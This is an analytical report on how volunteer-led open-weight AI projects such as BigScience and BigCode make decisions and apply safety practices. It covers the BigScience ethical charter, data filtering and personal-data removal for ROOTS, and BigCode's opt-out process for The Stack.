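# Introducing safety practices into volunteer-led open-weight AI projects

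## Volunteer AI projects and how they decide

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developers publish its weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The weights are the billions of numbers that store what the model learnt in training. BLOOM, a multilingual language model from 2022, is open-weight. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. It runs on servers the company controls, and customers send it requests. The difference matters for safety because, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, developers know much less about how people use a model that runs on the users' own hardware.

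Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* treats openness as a gradient, in which a developer may release the weights but keep the training data closed, or release code with little documentation of how it evaluated the system. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, those with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. For the other models, outsiders cannot directly check what the developer filtered out of the training data.

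A volunteer-led project is one in which most contributors receive no pay from the project and are free to stop, even if a company or charity supplies staff or computing. The best-known case is BigScience, which produced BLOOM. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1,000 volunteer researchers worked on it between May 2021 and July 2022. The paper compares BigScience with The Turing Way, a data-science handbook written by over 400 volunteers, and with a Mozilla working group on trustworthy AI. Anyone could join any of the three through a mailing list, a chat channel or a video call. Although BigScience and The Turing Way ran mostly on unpaid work, both filled some leadership roles by formal hiring. BigScience hired through Hugging Face, a company with its own research staff, and The Turing Way through the Alan Turing Institute. These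 employees managed funding, logistics and infrastructure.

Safety practices are repeatable steps meant to reduce harm from a dataset, model or tool, such as filtering the training data, testing a model before release or removing personal data. In a volunteer-led project, someone has to want to do this work and the people affected have to tolerate the result, whereas a manager in a company can make it part of someone's job.

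### Open-weight models in 2026

Companies make the strongest open-weight models, which now trail the strongest closed ones by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. All of these figures may understate the lag. An analysis on the forum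 LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that chip shortages and new defences against copying could widen the Chinese lag to nine months. Even if these higher estimates are right, a capability that only closed-model companies can offer and monitor today would reach private computers within about a year, and nobody could monitor it there.

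Volunteer projects do not train models at this level. They matter mainly through datasets, tools and smaller models that other people reuse. EleutherAI, a research collective that formed after OpenAI decided not to release GPT-3, maintains one library for training language models and another for testing them. One of its developers told Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, that dozens of users run the training library in production and thousands run the testing library. EleutherAI also assembled The Pile, a text dataset that a developer at the Beijing Academy of AI named as one of the academy's two primary sources of training data. People who had worked on BigScience later took its code and techniques to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. When volunteers remove something harmful from a shared dataset, models built on it benefit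 even if their developers never considered the problem, but those models are also exposed to anything harmful the volunteers miss.

Download statistics give a rough idea of how much activity lies outside companies. Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old models attract automatic downloads that nobody uses. On that count, models from unaffiliated accounts drew 38.7% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. This figure is not the market share of volunteer projects, because many such accounts belong to individuals, and Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of developers who compress, adapt or repackage models that others trained.

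### Consensus, core teams and forks

In a consensus decision, a group addresses the concerns of those affected before deciding, and a majority does not overrule a minority. Karsten Wade, a consultant with more than 20 years of experience in open-source governance, explains in All Things Open's *The power of consensus* that outvoting a minority may drive it away, because participants can leave if they dislike a decision. He calls an objection a "blocker" if the person raising it is willing to leave over it. Under rough consensus, which Wade attributes to the Internet Engineering Task Force (a body that sets internet standards) and the Apache software projects, the group must address even one hard blocker. If it cannot do so in time, it can extend the deadline, or adopt the parts that everyone accepts and return to the dispute later.

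Wade's example is the definition of open-source AI that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open-source licences, was drafting in October 2024. Several vocal members of the community objected to the draft, and Wade recommended releasing version 1.0 and returning to their objections afterwards. This is one practitioner's opinion, and the example is more troubling than he suggests. If people object to the definition itself, publishing it decides against them for as long as version 1.0 stands. Safety decisions often raise the same problem, since a group cannot partly release a dataset while it discusses whether the dataset is fit to release. Consensus also lets one determined member hold up a decision whatever the objection, so it can delay a content filter as well as a risky release.

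Lazy consensus is a rule by which a proposal passes if nobody objects within a stated time. Suppose a maintainer announces on Monday that she will strip e-mail addresses from a dataset on Thursday. If nobody replies, she goes ahead. The rule suits volunteers because people who have no opinion don't have to do anything. Its weakness is that silence may mean either that people agree or that nobody read the message. The community leaders whom Ding and colleagues interviewed described "lurking", or following a project without taking part, as common.

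Larger projects divide the work among self-organised working groups. BigScience had groups for multilinguality, bias evaluation, data governance and environmental impact, among others. Members chose groups according to their skills and interests, so an unpopular subject can end up with few people.

A project's core team is the few people with access rights to its repositories, servers, accounts or computing. At EleutherAI, the core team decides which changes enter the two libraries. Its developer told Linåker and colleagues, "We value community input", but said that the team makes the decisions because a careless change could break the work of everyone who already depends on the software.

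A fork is a copy of a project that others develop under their own rules. Forks of conventional software often follow a disagreement, but people also routinely fork AI models just to adapt them. For example, volunteers around Aya, a multilingual model from the research lab Cohere for AI, built a version called Maya that also handles images, without active involvement from the lab's own team. The people who run a fork decide for themselves which of the original project's safety practices to keep.

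### Five types of governance

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and sorted the projects into five types by who runs them.

- Single-company projects, such as Meta's Llama and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Company staff make the decisions, and outsiders mostly arrive after release, as users who can send requests.
- Single-research-institute projects, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and SEA-LION from AI Singapore. The institute has authority, though partners and donors gain influence through what they supply. AI Singapore requires a contract for most outside contributions.
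- Multi-organisation research projects, such as OpenGPT-X, in which ten German organisations each took on a part of the work under a grant agreement.
- Non-profit-sponsored grassroots projects, such as EleutherAI's Pythia models and the Polish model Bielik, from the SpeakLeash Foundation. People employed by the non-profit, or close to it, decide on the main models and tools, while the wider community runs initiatives of its own.
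- Company-sponsored grassroots projects, with BigScience as the main example. Hugging Face coordinated the volunteers, was the only party in contact with the administrators of the French public supercomputer, and had the final say through its chief scientific officer.

Only the non-profit-sponsored and company-sponsored grassroots projects are volunteer-led in the sense used here. The line between the two types is not always clear. Cohere for AI, the lab that organised Aya, is the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, and the study lists Aya under non-profit sponsorship in one passage and company sponsorship in another. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, and the lab set the structure, pace and deadlines. In either case, the volunteers depended on an organisation they did not control.

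The researchers began with the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria for reuse. Community-driven projects were missing from the resulting sample, so they added several they already knew about. This fits with the idea that volunteer work reaches users mostly through other people's models. The evidence is limited because the researchers interviewed only one developer for most projects and no more than three for any. They did not separately interview ordinary contributors, who might describe the distribution of power differently. Apart from copyright and data licensing, safety hardly came up in the interviews.

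### What a project can and cannot enforce

A volunteer-led project cannot order anyone to work. When someone suggests a new project to EleutherAI and no staff member has time for it, the staff ask whether that person wants to lead it. If not, the project doesn't go ahead. Masakhane, a grassroots community for research on African languages, hired a community manager because the volunteers doing the job kept moving on. Safety practices that are dull and never finished, such as answering requests to delete personal data, will have a similar problem. Membership is also a poor guide to how many people will do such work. The SpeakLeash Foundation has about 3,500 passive members on its chat server and 100 active ones.

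A project also cannot discipline a member the way an employer can, because it has no salary to withhold and no contract to end. The core team can revoke someone's access or ban them from the chat server, but that person keeps their skills and their copy of the files, and may lose nothing they care about.

A volunteer project cannot stop a fork. An open licence gives everyone permission to copy and change the work. A more restrictive licence gives the project grounds for a complaint, but somebody has to pursue it, usually after the copy is already circulating. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions altered to remove the tendency to refuse requests.

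The core team controls things that other people want to use. It can refuse a code change, as EleutherAI's does to keep its libraries consistent. It can withhold computing, which is a strong power before a model exists, because hardly any volunteer can pay for a large training run alone. At SpeakLeash, the founders make the critical decisions about training. The core team can also shut down a server, along with any service that runs on it, or remove a file from the project's download page. It can withdraw the project's name from a fork, which then has to find users without the original's reputation. Meta does the opposite with Llama, whose licence requires the makers of derivative models to keep the trademark in the models' names. A volunteer project without a registered trademark may have to rely on a public statement that it is no longer responsible for the fork.

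These powers can all prevent something, but none of them can get a job done. A core team can keep an unfiltered dataset off its page indefinitely and still have no one to write the filter. Persuading two or three people with access rights may be enough to block a bad release, but a lasting safety practice needs volunteers who keep it going or a sponsor who pays someone to.

### Who must act for a safety practice to take effect

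Safety practices differ in how many people must cooperate for them to work. The table sorts seven practices by who must act. This sorting is inferred from who holds the access rights and the copies in such projects, and individual projects will differ from it. A dash means the practice does not normally depend on that party.

| Practice | One maintainer | A working group | Every contributor | The hosting platform | The downstream user |
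|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering before training | Applies the filter to the final dataset | Chooses what to remove | – | – | – |
| Removal of personal data | Publishes the cleaned version | Finds the data and answers requests | – | – | Replaces older copies |
| Testing before release | Holds the release until the results are in | Designs and runs the tests | – | – | – |
| Documentation | Writes and publishes it | – | Reports where their data came from | – | Reads it and heeds it |
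| Licence terms | Attaches the licence | Drafts or selects the terms | Agrees to release their work under them | – | Complies |
| Output filters | Includes the filter in the release | – | – | – | Leaves the filter switched on |
| Withdrawal after release | Deletes the project's own file | – | – | Removes copies that others uploaded | Deletes downloaded copies |

Data filtering and testing before release depend least on the cooperation of strangers. A small group can do both, and small groups already do most of the training. A SpeakLeash developer told Linåker and colleagues that involving some 300 people in training would be "very unoptimized". Filtering also affects the weights themselves, so a user who wants the missing material back has to find it and train the model further, which takes more effort than switching off a separate safeguard. But filtering offers little protection against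 someone who has the material and a modest amount of computing power.

Testing is easier to share out, because a large evaluation can consist of many small judgements. SpeakLeash's community contributed over 60,000 responses to surveys that assessed toxic content. But test results affect a release only if the person who can publish the file will wait for them, or withhold it if they are bad. The table therefore lists a maintainer alongside the working group, even though the group does nearly all the work.

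Documentation and licence terms depend on far more people. One maintainer can write the page that describes a dataset, but if a hundred volunteers supplied the data, the page is only as accurate as what they reported. Changing the licence may require agreement from people who contributed under the old terms. After release, both practices also rely on users whom the project may never hear from.

Output filters, which check what a model produces and block some of it, are the safety practice least suited to open-weight models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Determined users can, but the general claim is too strong, because many people never change the default settings and the filter keeps working for them. It also works if the project runs the model on its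 own server, where users have no access to the code. Mozilla argues more broadly that safety depends on the deployment environment, moderation and governance as much as on the model. A volunteer project usually has a say in those only for the services it runs itself.

Withdrawing a model after release is the closest thing to an emergency brake, but it requires the most cooperation. A maintainer can delete a file within minutes, but the platform then has to find the copies that other people uploaded, some of them under new names or with altered weights. No one can reach the copies on private computers. Deleting the original Llama files, for example, would not remove any of the fine-tuned versions that users had re-uploaded, which a developer at Meta estimated at about 60,000.

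## The BigScience ethical charter

BigScience built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, and tried to settle questions of values and data before training it. Its members wrote an ethical charter to guide the rest of the work, from the choice of texts to the licence. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, contrast this with the "train first, ask questions later" approach they saw elsewhere in AI. They took part in the project, as did most of the people who have described it in detail.

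The idea came out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and representatives of GENCI and IDRIS, the French public bodies that respectively built and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. The machine had nearly 2,700 graphics processors, and the group soon settled on training a model of about 100 billion parameters. Private companies trained most models of that size, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm. In their application for a large grant of computing time, the organisers named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. People who joined later could interpret and add to these values but had no part in choosing the original three.

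The French government supplied the computing, and Hugging Face paid for staff. Most discussions took place on Hugging Face's company chat system, which volunteers joined as guests. Linåker and colleagues found that the company was also the volunteers' only link to the supercomputer's administrators and had final authority over decisions.

### Working groups and consensus

The organisers wanted the project's topics to depend on who joined. Before the launch event in May 2021, they proposed 10 working groups to match the expertise of the first participants, and they invited later arrivals to start new ones. The number of groups grew to 30, and several of them designed and engineered the model. The members working on ethics and law held a week-long event at which 30 legal scholars studied the rules in different countries. A few groups, such as one on biomedical data, became separate projects.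 The organisers allowed this so that volunteers could benefit from their work even if it did not contribute to BLOOM.

Each group had several chairs, who met the chairs of the other groups in bi-weekly calls. Under the project's consensus rule, a group had to address the concerns of everyone directly affected by a decision and everyone with relevant expertise before moving on. The rule did not require all members to agree, so a specialist in Catalan texts, for example, could not have delayed a choice of hardware.

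The rule works only if people hear about a decision in time, so the chairs had to tell other groups when something relevant to them was under discussion. The project prioritized written communication to include people in distant time zones. Anyone could read the working documents in a shared online folder, and each group's members could edit that group's documents. Live meetings conveyed nuance better but were hard to arrange with participants on every continent. Respondents to a survey at the end of the project rated communication within their groups very highly and communication across groups much lower. If their experience was typical, some members probably heard about decisions that affected them only when it was too late to object.

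### Writing the charter

The drafters began by adopting the moral framework of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and that their order of priority can vary without making any of them unimportant. This suited a project with members in dozens of countries, because people could accept the same values without ranking them in the same way. The drafters connected value pluralism to the Confucian idea of harmony, which presupposes that different parties coexist.

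They then separated intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which matter as a means to something else. They did this so the project could later replace an extrinsic value without reopening the argument about its intrinsic ones.

Members drafted the charter by alternating between bi-weekly live meetings and written discussion, in chat and in comments on the document. According to Akiki and colleagues, defining the values was emotional, and the live meetings gave members a way to work through those emotions. Getting people to take part took a lot of effort at first, but engagement rose once a first draft gave members something concrete to discuss. Experts in applied ethics and law made the final revisions.

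The project adopted the finished charter by questionnaire. This reached collaborators who had no time for ethical discussions, probably a large group because members had other jobs, but it left less room to discuss individual points. A member who thinks the definition of openness is too broad can register her objection on a form, but she cannot find out whether others share it or work out a new wording with them, as she could in a meeting. A questionnaire is therefore closer to a vote than to the project's own consensus rule. Akiki and colleagues do not report how many people answered it or how the drafters dealt with any disagreement.

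### What members committed to

*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reprints the charter. The charter has five intrinsic values, and for four of them the drafters named an extrinsic value as the means of achieving it.

| Intrinsic value | Means | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Interdisciplinarity | Equal access to the project's results without discrimination, and a sense of belonging |
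| Diversity | Multilingualism | Members from many countries, fields and kinds of institution |
| Reproducibility | Transparency | Experiments that other researchers can repeat |
| Openness | Accessibility | Open participation, and open release that takes the model's risks into account |
| Responsibility | – | Individual and collective responsibility for social and environmental effects |

Responsibility is the value closest to safety, and it is the only one for which the charter gives no means of achieving it. The drafters did promise tools to monitor and lower the carbon footprint and a legal guide for researchers on intellectual property and privacy, but neither would stop anyone from misusing the model. On misuse, the drafters wrote that they could not predict every use and referred readers to the licence and the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and intended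 uses.

The charter also has no sanctions. Members were accountable individually and as a group, but the charter has no procedure for deciding whether someone has broken it. Members who disagreed with a value had a right to object "at appropriate times and places", but the charter has no procedure for this either. Pistilli and colleagues, who all worked for Hugging Face, acknowledge that a charter alone is hard to enforce. Since BigScience could not discipline its members as an employer can, it needed a binding document, such as a licence, to enforce its values. BigScience did not even enforce standard style conventions for its code.

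Pistilli and colleagues think much of the charter's benefit comes from writing it. When collaborators discuss and negotiate what they care about at the start of a project, they practise a kind of moral reasoning that they can use in later decisions. This is plausible for the people who attended the meetings and argued over the drafts. It applies much less to those who only filled in the questionnaire, which the organisers had introduced to reach people who had missed the discussion.

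### How diversity shaped the ROOTS dataset

BigScience assembled the ROOTS dataset, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, to train BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) names diversity and inclusivity as the charter values that mattered most to the data work, and the effect of diversity is the easiest to follow.

BigScience started by choosing languages, whereas most builders of large language models had started from whatever text was easy to download. Its members chose 13 target groups, including Arabic, Basque, Indonesian, the Niger-Congo languages and programming languages, partly according to which languages they knew. They then documented possible sources before collecting any text. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) describes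 the online form they built to do this. A volunteer who knew of, say, a newspaper archive or a radio station entered its language, its region, its owner or manager, and the licence under which others could use it.

The form also asked which kinds of personal data the source probably contained: general details such as names and addresses, identifying numbers, or sensitive information such as health, religion or political opinions. The default answer was that a source contained personal data, and anyone who disagreed had to give a reason, for example that the texts were fiction. This is a good default because a volunteer in a hurry will flag too many sources rather than too few.

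In the last three months of 2021, BigScience worked with local communities such as Masakhane, Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI to hold online events where volunteers filled in the form for particular regions. Only 41 people submitted entries, but the catalogue reached 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. These sources, other websites and collections that members proposed, and a large body of code together made up 62% of ROOTS.

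The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of text from web pages. Because diversity was one of the charter's values, native speakers of each language set the filters for this text. They looked at samples in a visual tool and chose a cutoff for each measure of quality. One measure was the share of common grammatical words, which tends to be low on pages that spammers generate for search engines. The filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents, 17.2% of the English ones and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. If no native speaker could supply the settings for a language, BigScience left that language's web pages out.

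Native speakers also compiled the word lists for a filter against pornographic spam. They were told to keep only words that people systematically use in a sexual context, and to delete insults and any word referring to race or sexual orientation. A longer list would have removed many harmless pages, such as news about gay rights or medical advice. The filter removed about 1% of documents in each language. However, it was not designed to catch racist or abusive text, and BLOOM's model card warns that the model may generate hateful, abusive or violent language.

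The charter's commitment to diversity influenced how ROOTS was built more than the share of each language in it. English makes up 30% of the corpus. Languages native to Africa account for about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with more than 1,300 gigabytes for those of Europe and Asia. Bambara, a West African language, has less than half a megabyte, roughly the length of one novel. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on medium to large digitised sources over-represents privileged voices. Even when a project invites Bambara speakers to choose sources, they can choose only from texts that have been digitised.

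It is also unclear how much of this was due to the charter. Laurençon and colleagues describe it as the starting point for the ethical work on data. McMillan-Major and colleagues instead credit values that the data working groups had laid out, and inclusion already appeared in the grant application. The same people might well have built the same catalogue without a charter. The charter had a clearer effect on access, because BigScience released a large part of ROOTS only to people who committed to the charter. Such a promise is easy to give and hard to check, but users at least learn from it what the project expects of them.

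### Data governance and the fixed training date

A separate working group considered who should control language data after its collection. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, report that the group read the project's working documents and identified eight values that members kept raising. Some overlap with the charter, but others are new, including privacy, the right of individuals and communities to control whether public resources include their language data, and a right to share in the benefits of its use.

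The claim to a share of the benefits came from members with ties to Africa and South-East Asia who had doubts about openness. They pointed out that fully open data can be exploitative, since a community gives its texts away and companies elsewhere profit. The group also gave local knowledge precedence in local decisions because it recognised that its members represented only a small part of the world's language users.

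To put these values into practice, the group proposed a Data Stewardship Organization, in which the people and institutions with rights in the data would help decide how to build and manage a collection. The proposal appeared in June 2022, weeks before the release of BLOOM, when BigScience had already assembled the dataset and was training the model on it. Academic papers usually appear some time after the work they describe, but the group was still describing the organization as a future structure.

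This reflects a problem with the order of work. Akiki and colleagues explain that a project should first understand data governance, then identify sources, then prepare the data, and finally use an analysis of the data to improve the governance. BigScience had computing time only for a fixed period, which set a deadline for the dataset, so the groups had to do as much as possible in parallel. Akiki and colleagues say that this worked better for some parts than for others.

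The removal of personal data was one of the parts that suffered. Volunteers developed a tool called muliwai to find names and other personal details in more than 100 languages. It marked the likely names in a sentence, translated the sentence into another language and checked whether the marks still made sense. BigScience did not use it on ROOTS because, according to Laurençon and colleagues, the dataset was too large, nobody had been able to fully assess how the changes would affect the text for training, and the computing slot left too little time. The project used simple pattern matching instead, which finds e-mail addresses, social media handles, internet addresses and numbers such as phone and credit card numbers. It does not recognise a person's name or a description of their illness. The project knew about this risk, since its catalogue form had included questions about these details,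 but it lacked the time and tools to deal with it.

More time would not have resolved the conflict over OSCAR. Laurençon and colleagues describe its use as in tension with consent and privacy, because it is nearly impossible to identify the people who wrote the text on crawled web pages and ask their permission. BigScience used it anyway, partly because earlier models had relied on similar data and BLOOM would have been hard to compare with them without it. The project was also about a third short of the amount of text that would make the best use of its computing budget. Value pluralism leaves this kind of conflict open. The charter did not rank a useful scientific result against members' responsibility to strangers, and the size of the computing grant was a strong reason to use the data.

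### Who took part

Over 1,200 people registered with BigScience and received access to its communication channels. Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released results for 365 of them, or about 30%. The figure of more than 1,000 volunteers, commonly used to describe BigScience, is therefore closer to the number who registered than to the number who demonstrably contributed. The count of 365 probably misses some people, because someone who argued over the charter in meetings but never worked on the data, code or papers may not have left the kind of trace the researchers looked for.

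The project's geographic reach also looks smaller on the stricter count. Jernite and colleagues mention participants from 60 countries, but the traced contributors lived in 38, with the largest group in the United States.

Only 24 people, about 2% of those registered, answered the closing survey. Their answers cannot represent the whole project, and people who had lost interest or left in frustration were probably less likely to reply. Most respondents had a background in computer science and worked mainly with other computer scientists, although the project aimed to mix disciplines. Respondents liked the project's openness and inclusive community. They criticised the dominance of English and said it was hard to navigate the many groups and channels after joining late. About 16 respondents, almost 70%, said they would join a follow-up project.

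### Pay, legal status and Hugging Face's role

BigScience never became a legal entity. The organisers discussed founding one several times but decided it would take too long. Staying informal let researchers at companies join without formal approval from their managers, which a consortium would have required. But it put off companies whose legal departments wanted a formal partner to deal with. It also meant that the project had no way to pay contributors and no money for expenses other than computing, such as licence fees for texts. This was hard to reconcile with the data governance group's view that people should share in the benefits from their language data.

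Because the work was unpaid, every task depended on someone wanting to do it and having time outside their other duties. Deciding by consensus made this harder when there was a deadline. Hugging Face often solved this problem by committing its own resources. Two of its employees, one full-time and one part-time, worked as programme managers. Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects invest in such roles early.

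They go further and write that it is "far from certain" the project would have achieved what it did without Hugging Face's resources. The claim is flattering to Hugging Face, which employed three of the seven authors, but it is more believable because it is awkward for people who wanted to show that open collaboration works. The survey is consistent with it, since most answers about what to do differently asked for more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier. However, no comparable project attempted the same task without paid coordinators, so nobody can say how much difference the coordinators made.

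BigScience needed the staff largely because it had taken on so much. Akiki and colleagues estimate that a far smaller team, made up of the engineers and some of the modelling groups, could have trained a multilingual model on a filtered version of OSCAR. They reject this option because it would have abandoned the goals of responsibility and inclusivity. On their account, the charter, the catalogue and the legal work were as much the purpose of the project as the model. But each additional question added work that had to be done in a certain order, which made planning harder for volunteers.

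### After the workshop

BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022 and released BLOOM in early July. Some working groups carried on, and Ding and colleagues report that members kept collaborating, though less intensively. The project also led to a European Commission-funded consortium on models that combine speech and text, and to BigCode, which applied a similar approach to models that write code.

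The charter's influence continued mainly through other documents. BLOOM's licence names the charter as one of the sources of its terms. The volunteers who drafted the charter had promised that BigScience would review and update it from time to time, because they regarded ethics as an ongoing process. But once the meetings ended, the project had no legal entity with a duty to keep that promise, and the volunteers were free to move on.

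## Opt-outs and privacy work in BigCode

BigCode began in September 2022 as a successor to BigScience, with the aim of building language models for writing computer code. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow ran it. The project produced The Stack, a dataset of public source code, and used it to train the models SantaCoder (December 2022), StarCoder (May 2023) and StarCoder2 (2024). Most of the developers who wrote this code had no connection with the project. BigCode let them withdraw their code, and it tried to remove passwords, names and other personal data before training.

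### Working groups and a steering committee

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project made decisions. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit. Once admitted, they could join any working group or task force and take part in its decisions. If members could not settle a question, the group's lead arranged a discussion, and the steering committee broke the tie as a last resort. The committee also approved new groups and set the research strategy. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, and the core team that supported them came from the same two companies.

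BigScience had no written tie-breaker, although Hugging Face had the final say there too. Under BigCode's rule, volunteers at least know in advance who will decide, but they have no more power than they did in BigScience. Hughes and colleagues do not report how often the committee had to decide.

On 4 May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries, including 222 in the United States and 60 in India. The two companies contributed staff time equal to six full-time employees for the whole project. Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers contributed at least as much. Split evenly among some 600 volunteers, that minimum would be less than half an hour a week each, so a small share probably did most of the unpaid work.

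The companies also supplied the computing. ServiceNow had spent several months collecting code from GitHub, the main website for sharing software, before the project launched. Volunteers therefore joined too late to decide whether to collect the code, but they could influence how BigCode filtered it and handled objections.

### How a developer opts out

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Selection by licence.** BigCode kept code from repositories (project folders on GitHub) with a permissive licence, which places few limits on copying, changing and redistributing software.
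2. **Lookup.** A web tool called "Am I in The Stack" shows developers which of their repositories the dataset contains.
3. **Request.** The tool generates a link that opens a removal request on GitHub. A developer who is already logged in can send it in two clicks, for all of their repositories or only some.
4. **Check.** Software confirms that the request came from the GitHub username that owns the repositories.
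5. **Removal.** BigCode leaves the code out of the next version and stores the request so that later versions exclude it too.

When Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) selected code by licence for *The Stack*, they at first counted three "weak copyleft" licences as permissive, although these require people who modify the licensed files to share their changes on the same terms. They learnt of the mistake after finishing their experiments and removed the affected files, which made up less than 0.5% of the Python code.

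Hughes and colleagues also contradict themselves on credit. They write that they kept only licences without an attribution clause, because a model cannot reliably credit the code it learnt from. But their list includes the MIT licence, which requires copies to carry the original copyright notice. BigCode released a search tool for checking whether generated code matches something in the dataset, but users have to run it themselves.

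Timing limits what an opt-out request can achieve. The Stack had been public for almost three weeks when the lookup tool appeared on 15 November 2022. BigCode's *Datasets* lists that day as the cut-off for requests to leave version 1.1, and 9 February 2023 as the cut-off for version 1.2. Anyone who downloads the dataset must agree to switch to the latest allowed version, but BigCode has no obvious way to check that they do. People had downloaded it 50,200 times by May 2023. A request that arrives after training has no effect on the finished model, because no one has a dependable method for removing particular information from its weights.

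### The 44 people who opted out

When BigCode processed the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023). We can't infer from this how many developers objected, because BigCode publicised the opt-out tool mainly through its own posts on Twitter, and the figure doesn't distinguish developers who never saw those posts from those who saw them and approved.

In the first stage, BigCode asked people why they were opting out. Some wanted the project to ask permission first, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying them. Others worried that they could be legally liable if someone traced a model's output back to their work. Still others said their code was too poor to learn from or contained personal data. Better filtering would help with the personal data, but not with the objections about payment or permission.

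Opting out also doesn't cover copies in other people's repositories. Suppose a developer withdraws a repository, but a student has already copied its files into a coursework repository, as the licence allows. The tool treats the student as that repository's owner, so the developer cannot remove it. BigCode also removes near-duplicates, keeping one file from each group of similar ones, but this doesn't help if it keeps the student's file. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the problem but have no solution.

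Tying requests to repository owners causes a different difficulty in shared projects. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a forum thread among volunteers who develop the NixOS operating system, a contributor objected to a later version of the dataset but had no power to withdraw the organisation's repositories. Another member, who said he was happy for models to learn from his contributions, put the matter on the agenda of NixOS's steering committee. If the committee agrees with him, the objector's code in those repositories will stay in the dataset.

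### StarCoder2 and The Stack v3

For StarCoder2, BigCode announced the coming training run on X (formerly Twitter) and gave developers until 20 November 2023 to object. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, report that 91 users and organisations objected. BigCode removed 1,561 of their repositories, which took 22,066 files out of the source code. By comparison, a scan for malicious software removed 59,442 files out of 654 million.

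The second version of the dataset also filtered less strictly by licence, because it included files for which BigCode's software found no licence. Publishing code without a licence does not normally give anyone permission to reuse it. BigCode meanwhile excluded copyleft code, partly because it was unsure how copyleft developers felt about training. The dataset therefore left out code from developers who had allowed reuse on conditions, but included code from others who had not allowed it. The opt-out, which supplemented the licence for other code, was the only safeguard for unlicensed code.

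Some owners of such code complained. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, one developer demanded that the company stop distributing an unlicensed website, and staff replied with a link to the opt-out form. Another developer, arborelia, objected in the same thread that BigCode had removed their code from version 2.1 while Hugging Face still offered version 2.0.1, which contained it. Hugging Face's code for the lookup tool confirms that StarCoder2 was trained on version 2.0.1. If the rest of the complaint is accurate, removing code from a new version achieves little while the previous version is still available.

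DeepLearning.AI reports in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* that Hugging Face's code research team, rather than BigCode, released a third version of the dataset in 2026. It covers 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025. The team kept both the opt-out and the unlicensed files.

### What 50 participants can show about consent

Between January and March 2023, BigCode members asked developers what they thought of the arrangement. They interviewed people at the Alan Turing Institute and in The Turing Way, whose code was in the dataset, and ran co-design workshops, where participants help shape a tool or rule, at Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival. The 50 participants in all were mostly from North America and Europe and included research scientists, software engineers and community managers.

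Most interviewees felt neutral or positive about models learning from their permissively licensed code. All of them liked the lookup tool, and none wanted to opt out. Hughes and colleagues conclude that people prefer to know whether their code is used and to have a choice about it.

This is reasonable evidence that the lookup tool is useful, since people valued it even though they planned to leave their code in. It is weak evidence of consent, because people who go to a workshop on data rights, or who work at an institute with a co-author on the governance card, are not typical GitHub developers. Few participants came from outside North America and Europe, although BigCode's second-largest group of members was from India.

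The sample would be too small even if it were random. If 6% of all developers wanted to withdraw their code, a random group of 50 would include none of them about one time in 20. Six percent of GitHub's millions of users would be a very large number of objectors.

The consultation also came after BigCode had published the dataset and chosen an opt-out. Participants could suggest improvements to the tool, and BigCode simplified the process in March 2023, but they had little chance of changing the decision to use an opt-out. Their answers also did not cover the unlicensed code that BigCode added later, since Hughes and colleagues report their views only on permissively licensed work.

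### The case for opt-in

Under an opt-in, BigCode would have used only code whose owners had agreed. One developer argued for this in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on the dataset's page, saying that consent means giving permission and he had never given any. Like lazy consensus, an opt-out treats silence as agreement. That is tolerable inside a project because members have at least agreed to keep up with its messages, but the developers whose code was in The Stack had not agreed to do so.

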